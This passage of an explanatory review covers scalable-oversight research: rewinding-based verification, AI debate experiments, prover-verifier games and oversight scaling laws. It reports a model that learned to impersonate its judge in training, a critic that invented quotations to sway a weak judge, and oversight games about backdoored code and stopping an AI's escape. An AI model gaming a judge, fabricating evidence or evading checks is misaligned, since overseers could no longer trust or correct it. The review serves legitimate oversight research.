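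The verifier's running time excludes a preprocessing step in which it reads the whole circuit once. The extra time is reasonable if an overseer applies the same checklist to thousands of documents. For a single document, preprocessing cancels the saving in computer time, but checking still requires fewer human answers.

A more serious condition is that the AI must have no memory outside the saved state. If it can write to a file, send a message or reach another copy of itself, it can keep track of the verifier's requests and adjust its replies accordingly. Guan and colleagues say that the guarantee then fails. Many AI agents use files and the Internet, so an overseer would have to cut these off during the check or restore them along with the model. The guarantee therefore depends on software that isolates the AI, though not on any cryptographic assumption.

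Guan and colleagues also want to avoid cryptographic assumptions because AI is putting them under more scrutiny. They cite as one example the October results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which they describe as still under review. Those results don't provide a practical attack on a hash function, so for now speed may be the stronger argument. They took Flock, a fast existing proof system for computations without an oracle, and replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the gain came from a lower security setting, which is possible because a dishonest prover can no longer retry in private until it succeeds, as it can in Flock. It gets one attempt per run, and the verifier sees it.

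### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues also tested their protocol with an oracle, a small neural network that predicts a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Given random sets of six pixels, it is right 59.4% of the time. The task was to decide whether the network would predict a particular digit from most of a large number of such views of an image. The researchers used 50 images and raised the number of views from 256 to 2^26, or about 67 million.

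| Views | Median questions the verifier asked | Verifier's time compared with doing the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times as long |
| About 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 times as long |
| About 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

The number of questions hardly changed because the robustness was similar at every size. Someone would typically have had to falsify about 30% of the network's answers to reverse the result. The risk of accepting a false output was below one in a trillion.

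The time comparison understates the benefit for human oversight, because the network's answers were already in a table and took almost no time to look up. If a person needed one minute per question, answering 67 million questions would take about 128 years without a break, while answering 80 would take an hour and twenty minutes. But the AI still has to produce all 67 million answers. In the experiment, the prover also looked them up, and it took about 60 times as long as the plain computation.

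The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but on a task that doesn't need it. Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority without an AI by asking about a similar number of random views. They also chose images whose results were already fairly robust. The protocol becomes useful when a long calculation follows the answers, or when later questions depend on earlier ones, but the experiment included neither.

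### Which real tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues leave this question open. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes anyway and a result that a few mistakes could overturn isn't worth much. Yet the motivating examples in both papers seem to lack it. Chen and colleagues take over the contract example from doubly-efficient debate, in which every passage has to be correct. If one clause in 10,000 is bad, a single false answer can hide it. Guan and colleagues begin with an AI that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken, where the answer might depend on one email.

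Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, as Chen and colleagues suggest, protects against careless reviewers but doesn't make the contract check robust. With 101 lawyers per clause there are 1,010,000 answers, and falsifying 51 of them is enough to hide a bad clause. That is about 0.005% of the answers, compared with 0.01% when one lawyer reads each clause. Spot-checks would then take about 59,000 questions, far more than asking one lawyer about every clause. A cleverer arrangement is unlikely to help much, because the AI has to misrepresent only one clause, as in the odd-or-even example. For work like this, an overseer needs either a second AI that will point out the flaw or enough people to read everything. The same problem arises in searching for a hidden backdoor in a program, and in many of the questions that people would most want to ask about an AI they distrust.

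A review of medical evidence might be a better candidate. Suppose experts judge the quality of several thousand studies and a statistical program combines the results. The conclusion could well hold even if 2% of the judgements were wrong. The program's calculation may also be too complicated to replace with a simple sample.

Even for a suitable task, robustness depends on the input. A few wrong answers could reverse a vote of 5,001 to 4,999, but not one of 6,000 to 4,000. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated the margin from all the answers, which a real overseer wouldn't have. For a vote, the AI can commit to a list that shows at least 60% in favour. If spot-checks then suggest that fewer than 10% of the entries are false, the true majority must be in favour too. More complicated calculations may not have such a simple margin.

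Both papers also treat the oracle as having one fixed answer to each question, and the verifier rejects after a single mismatch. But an honest AI can only predict what people will say. If its predictions are right 99% of the time, it has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 checks. The verifier could allow some mismatches if a false output required many more errors than an honest AI makes. For example, if an honest AI gets about 1% of answers wrong and a false output requires at least 10% to be wrong, allowing up to 12 mismatches in 300 checks would distinguish the two cases almost every time.

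All these protocols also require a description of the task that is complete except for people's answers. An overseer can write that description for a checklist or a statistical review, but not for a question such as whether an economic policy is wise. Chen and colleagues list, as an open problem, tasks that the overseer doesn't know how to do. Some forms of debate require less description from the overseer, because the AIs propose how to break a question into parts.

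## What experiments with human and model judges have found

The theorems about debate and interactive proofs apply to a verifier that carries out every check correctly. Real judges skip steps, trust confident speakers and make arithmetic mistakes. Since 2018 researchers have measured how much these errors matter. In some experiments the judge lacked information, usually because it couldn't see a text that the debaters had read. In others the judge could see everything but couldn't work out the answer on its own. Only the second kind tests the argument from complexity theory, in which a weak checker and a strong prover look at the same problem.

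### Judges that can see the whole problem

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker language models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle gives examples of one coloured grid being turned into another, and the solver has to infer the rule. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer. In the baseline, called consultancy, the stronger model argued for its own answer. In the debate, a second copy of that model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree.

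The table shows the gain in macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect answers equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate, in points | Judge verified (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
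| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67%, 53% |

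The Gemini result comes closest to what the theory predicts. Testing a rule on a grid is far easier than finding the rule. The judge could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it judged answers much better once a critic pointed to a grid that the proposed rule didn't fit.

In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so its critiques could add little. These judges also checked the answer themselves less often when a critic was present, and tended to summarize its objection as if it were testimony.

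Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts. The experiment therefore supports asking for one independent critique, but it provides little evidence about long debates that narrow a dispute to a single step, which give the debate theorem its power. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added maths problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and found that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability.

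### Earlier experiments, mostly with hidden information

The first test was in the 2018 paper that proposed debate, and it used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge saw only six pixels of an image, like the small network in the rewinding experiment. Two AIs that could see the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal.

Later researchers used long stories that the debaters could read in full, while the judge could read only short quotations. In 2022, short written debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4 as the debater. Khan and colleagues (2024) got good results with language models, and found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), from Google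 DeepMind, added maths, programming and logic tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge.

| Experiment | Judge | What the judge lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (2018) | Small network | Information | 88.9% accuracy with debate, 59.4% with random pixels |
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People | Information | 84% with debate, 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | People and weaker models | Information | People 88% with debate and 60% unaided, models 76% and 48% |
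| Google DeepMind (2024) | Weaker models | Information in some tasks, ability in others | With nothing hidden, no consistent gain over judges answering alone |

The large gains all occurred in experiments where the judge lacked information. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence of a story helps any judge who can read, so we can learn little from these results about problems that are too hard for the judge.

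### Training against a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AIs, with the judge's verdict as the reward. A judge's blind spots matter more in training than in a single debate, because the AI can learn to exploit them. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could see everything but solved only 66.7% of the test problems itself. When the model simply presented its solutions to the judge, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, the model was impersonating the judge or an opponent in about 90% of its answers.

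The researchers then trained the same model to also play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap to that level. The absolute gain is small, but the stability matters more, because without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

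The critic did not become honest. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers capped its critiques at 150 words. They also tested a weakened judge that couldn't reason privately and had to answer in under 50 words. The critic often invented quotations when facing this judge, and the judge accepted them. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage.

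When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on the correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it learned only slowly to convince the judge. Perhaps the judge was too hard to sway, or its verdicts were too erratic to learn from. A critic could therefore recognize the right answer and still fail to convince the judge, whereas the debate theorem assumes that the side that is right always has a winning argument.

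The judge also had more to do in this task than in the theorem, where it only has to check the one step in dispute. Here it had to decide whether the final answer was right, so after finding a flaw in the reasoning it might still have had to solve the problem itself.

### People as judges

Human judges seem to benefit from debate, at least on unfamiliar factual questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 507 people answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI argued for an assigned answer, and accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

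This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each question had two possible answers, so about 9 of the 16 points only bring the judges up to the 50% expected from guessing. With roughly 100 people per condition, the final 9-point difference between debate and consultancy could easily be chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not help.

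In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven model judges discuss each debate. A panel of seven copies of one model doesn't provide seven independent opinions. Judges in the minority on those panels gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% and 27.8% on panels of different models.

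*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a gain of 6.9% from debate when people judged claims about COVID-19, and a loss of 1.3% from consultancy. Both studies concern facts that the judge doesn't know and the debaters can state, so they come closer to testing judges who lack information than judges who lack ability, even though nobody hid a text from them.

Results also depend on the baseline. In many experiments, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easier to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a harder baseline, in which people consult a model that argues for whatever answer it thinks is right. In two studies, people who got extra help with judging did no better overall than this baseline. According to the paper, no published test known as of July 2025 had shown any oversight method beating it with human judges and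 a modern frontier model.

### What judges miss, and solutions written for checking

In the theorems, a check that exposes an error always leads to rejection, but *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example of a judge that accepted a short, tidy, and wrong solution to a school math problem. Willowdale has 2,000 people, Roseville has 500 fewer than three times as many, and Sun City has 1,000 more than twice as many as Roseville, so the correct answer for Sun City is 12,000. A model wrote that 3 × 2,000 − 500 = 550, did not double the result, and answered 1,550.

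Missing steps are even harder to notice than wrong ones, because they don't appear in the text and the judge must reconstruct the argument to find them. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) deleted a required calculation from worked solutions and asked models whether the answer followed. The models approved 78% to 99% of these solutions. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, approved 95.3%, but it objected to 29.3% of solutions that contained an invented fact.

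One remedy is to train the AI to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check. In a prover–verifier game, a small model learns to judge solutions while the prover learns to convince it, sometimes of a right answer and sometimes of a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried this on school maths and found that people short of time could also check the resulting solutions more easily. But *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports that the prover got only 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. The 2026 paper proposes to reduce this loss of accuracy by separating correctness from checkability.

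### An interactive proof with a fallible person

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, build the judge's mistakes into the theory. A person questions a language model about a fixed claim and carries out one check per round. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. The protection against false claims depends on two numbers:

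- q, an upper limit on the chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly;
- c, a lower limit on the chance that the person carries it out correctly.

A false claim fails if the check would expose it and the person does the check properly, which happens with a probability of at least c(1 − q). The chance that a false claim survives a round is therefore at most

1 − c(1 − q).

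Suppose a model multiplies two matrices, A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The true product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the model reports a matrix C with a 9 in place of the 8. To check C, the person picks a random vector t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct. With t = (0, 1), the results are (4, 8) and (4, 9), which exposes the error. With t = (1, 0), both are (4, 10), so the check misses the error. Two of the four possible vectors expose it, so the false claim passes half the time. For matrices of any size, the probability q that a false claim passes is at most 1/2, and the check takes much less arithmetic than a full multiplication.

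The next table shows what happens over several rounds with q = 1/2, if the model always answers the person's questions adequately.

| Checks required | False claim accepted, at most (c = 98%) | True claim accepted, at least (c = 98%) | False claim accepted, at most (c = 90%) | True claim accepted, at least (c = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% | 55% | 90% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 92% | 9.2% | 66% |
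| 5 | 3.5% | 90.4% | 5.03% | 59% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 88.6% | 2.8% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% | 0.3% | 35% |

Suppose the person wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. At 98% reliability, five checks meet both targets, but four could accept too many false claims and six could reject too many true ones. At 90% reliability, no number of checks is guaranteed to meet both targets. The figures for true claims are pessimistic because they count every human mistake as a rejection. The limit on false claims holds even if the model is dishonest and adapts its answers to earlier questions.

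Like the spot-checks on contracts, the method works badly when only one of many items may be flawed. If a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and the person checks one at random each time, q is 99%. With c at 90%, a schedule must pass 332 checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad one below 5%. The guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is then practically zero. Checking all 100 requirements once would be much better.

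Nobody has measured c for people questioning a language model. Zhang and colleagues compare five random checks with direct multiplication of two 20 × 20 matrices, and only the random checks meet the targets. But this result depends on an assumed figure for how mentally demanding the multiplication is, and if that figure is halved, direct multiplication meets the targets too. An average success rate from a human study wouldn't be enough to establish c, because c must also hold when the model phrases accurate answers in ways that make the person's work harder.

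### When the gap in ability grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play four games between an overseer and an opponent. They used the results to estimate how well oversight would work in a chain where a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then supervises the next, and oversight has to succeed at every step.

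| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The gap is in Elo points from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of such comparisons. Debate has the highest figure, 51.7%, but a judge tossing a coin would be right half the time, so this is almost no oversight. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading a given judge. These results are extrapolations from fitted curves, and in some debates the judges lacked a text that the debaters had.

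Other experiments suggest why a wider gap makes judging harder. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 models check the answers of 15 others. Weak models often contradicted themselves when they were wrong, which made their answers easy to reject. Stronger models made fewer of these obvious errors.

A judge that does well on easier questions can fail on harder ones. In tests that Zhang and colleagues report in *Trust but Verify* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about graduate-level science. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers without a revision and 15% of its wrong ones. When Sonnet was instructed to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it 6% to 9% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was right.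 Zhang and colleagues found that the strong results came from physics and chemistry, where Haiku knew enough to keep challenging Sonnet.

A judge can therefore be much weaker than the system it judges if it can still carry out the decisive check, as Gemini 3 Flash did with the puzzles. When it can't, more rounds of argument may not help. None of the experiments shows how often a person could do the decisive checks on a superhuman AI's work. Researchers need questions with known answers to score a judge, so they have mostly used problems that some people can already solve. Computer-checked proofs could let them use harder problems. People could judge debates about theorems whose proofs no expert has managed to read, and researchers could compare their verdicts with the proof checker's results.
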